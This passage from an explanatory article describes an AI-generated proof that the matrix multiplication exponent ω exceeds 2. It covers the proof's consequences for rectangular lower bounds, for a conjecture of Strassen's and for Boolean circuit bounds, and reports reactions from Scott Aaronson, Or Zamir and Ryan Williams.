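The function F* from the barrier has the same values on matrix products, but this calculation does not show whether the two also agree on products of longer polynomials.

The formula also turns the inequalities that researchers had used to bound ω into lower bounds on the number of multiplications. For instance, multiplying an n-by-n^k matrix by an n^k-by-n matrix takes at least n^(3(2+k)/4) multiplications in the sense of rank. For k = 2, this is n³, while the October upper bound is about n^3.125. When k exceeds 2/3, the lower bound grows faster than n², whereas about n² multiplications are enough for every k up to 1/2. These bounds use only the theorem for square matrices, but OpenAI's formalization also contains exact results for rectangular shapes.

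The value of ω also disproves a broader conjecture of Strassen's, that the asymptotic rank is at most d for a large class of d-by-d-by-d tensors. The tensor for multiplying 2-by-2 matrices belongs to this class and has d = 4, but its asymptotic rank is 2^(9/4), or about 4.76.

### How researchers reacted

Most researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. In August 2026, an online catalogue of open problems still listed ω = 2 as the conjecture under *Matrix Multiplication*, and listed no lower bound above n². There was little direct evidence for the conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) attributed opinions about it to a sense of how the world should be.

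In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalled that colleagues had often said they were extremely confident that ω = 2. He had been sceptical because he had seen no strong argument either way, and he felt vindicated by the new theorem.

The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson described two shocks. The first was learning the answer to a question from the late 1960s and finding that it was a rational number. The bigger one was that AI could prove any lower bound above 2. Aaronson had never expected proving such a bound to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve.

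Two other researchers, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT, noticed that the proof's distinctness bound also applies to Boolean circuits. Earlier lower bounds of this kind were only linear in the size of the input, whereas the new one is larger by a power of log n. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes Zamir and Williams's comments to New Scientist, published on December 4.

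OpenAI's paper did not highlight this consequence, although its Proposition 2.3 explains how to translate circuits into tensor networks. The Lean proof covered only the networks. Go Check Yourself formalized the translation and showed that a circuit with s gates and n input bits becomes a network with at most n + 3s + 2 nodes. For the lists in OpenAI's proof, a Boolean circuit therefore needs more than (n·w^η − 3n)/4 gates once w is large enough.

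Zamir was confident that the circuit bound was correct, but called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated" and said that researchers did not yet understand how the model had arrived at the bound.
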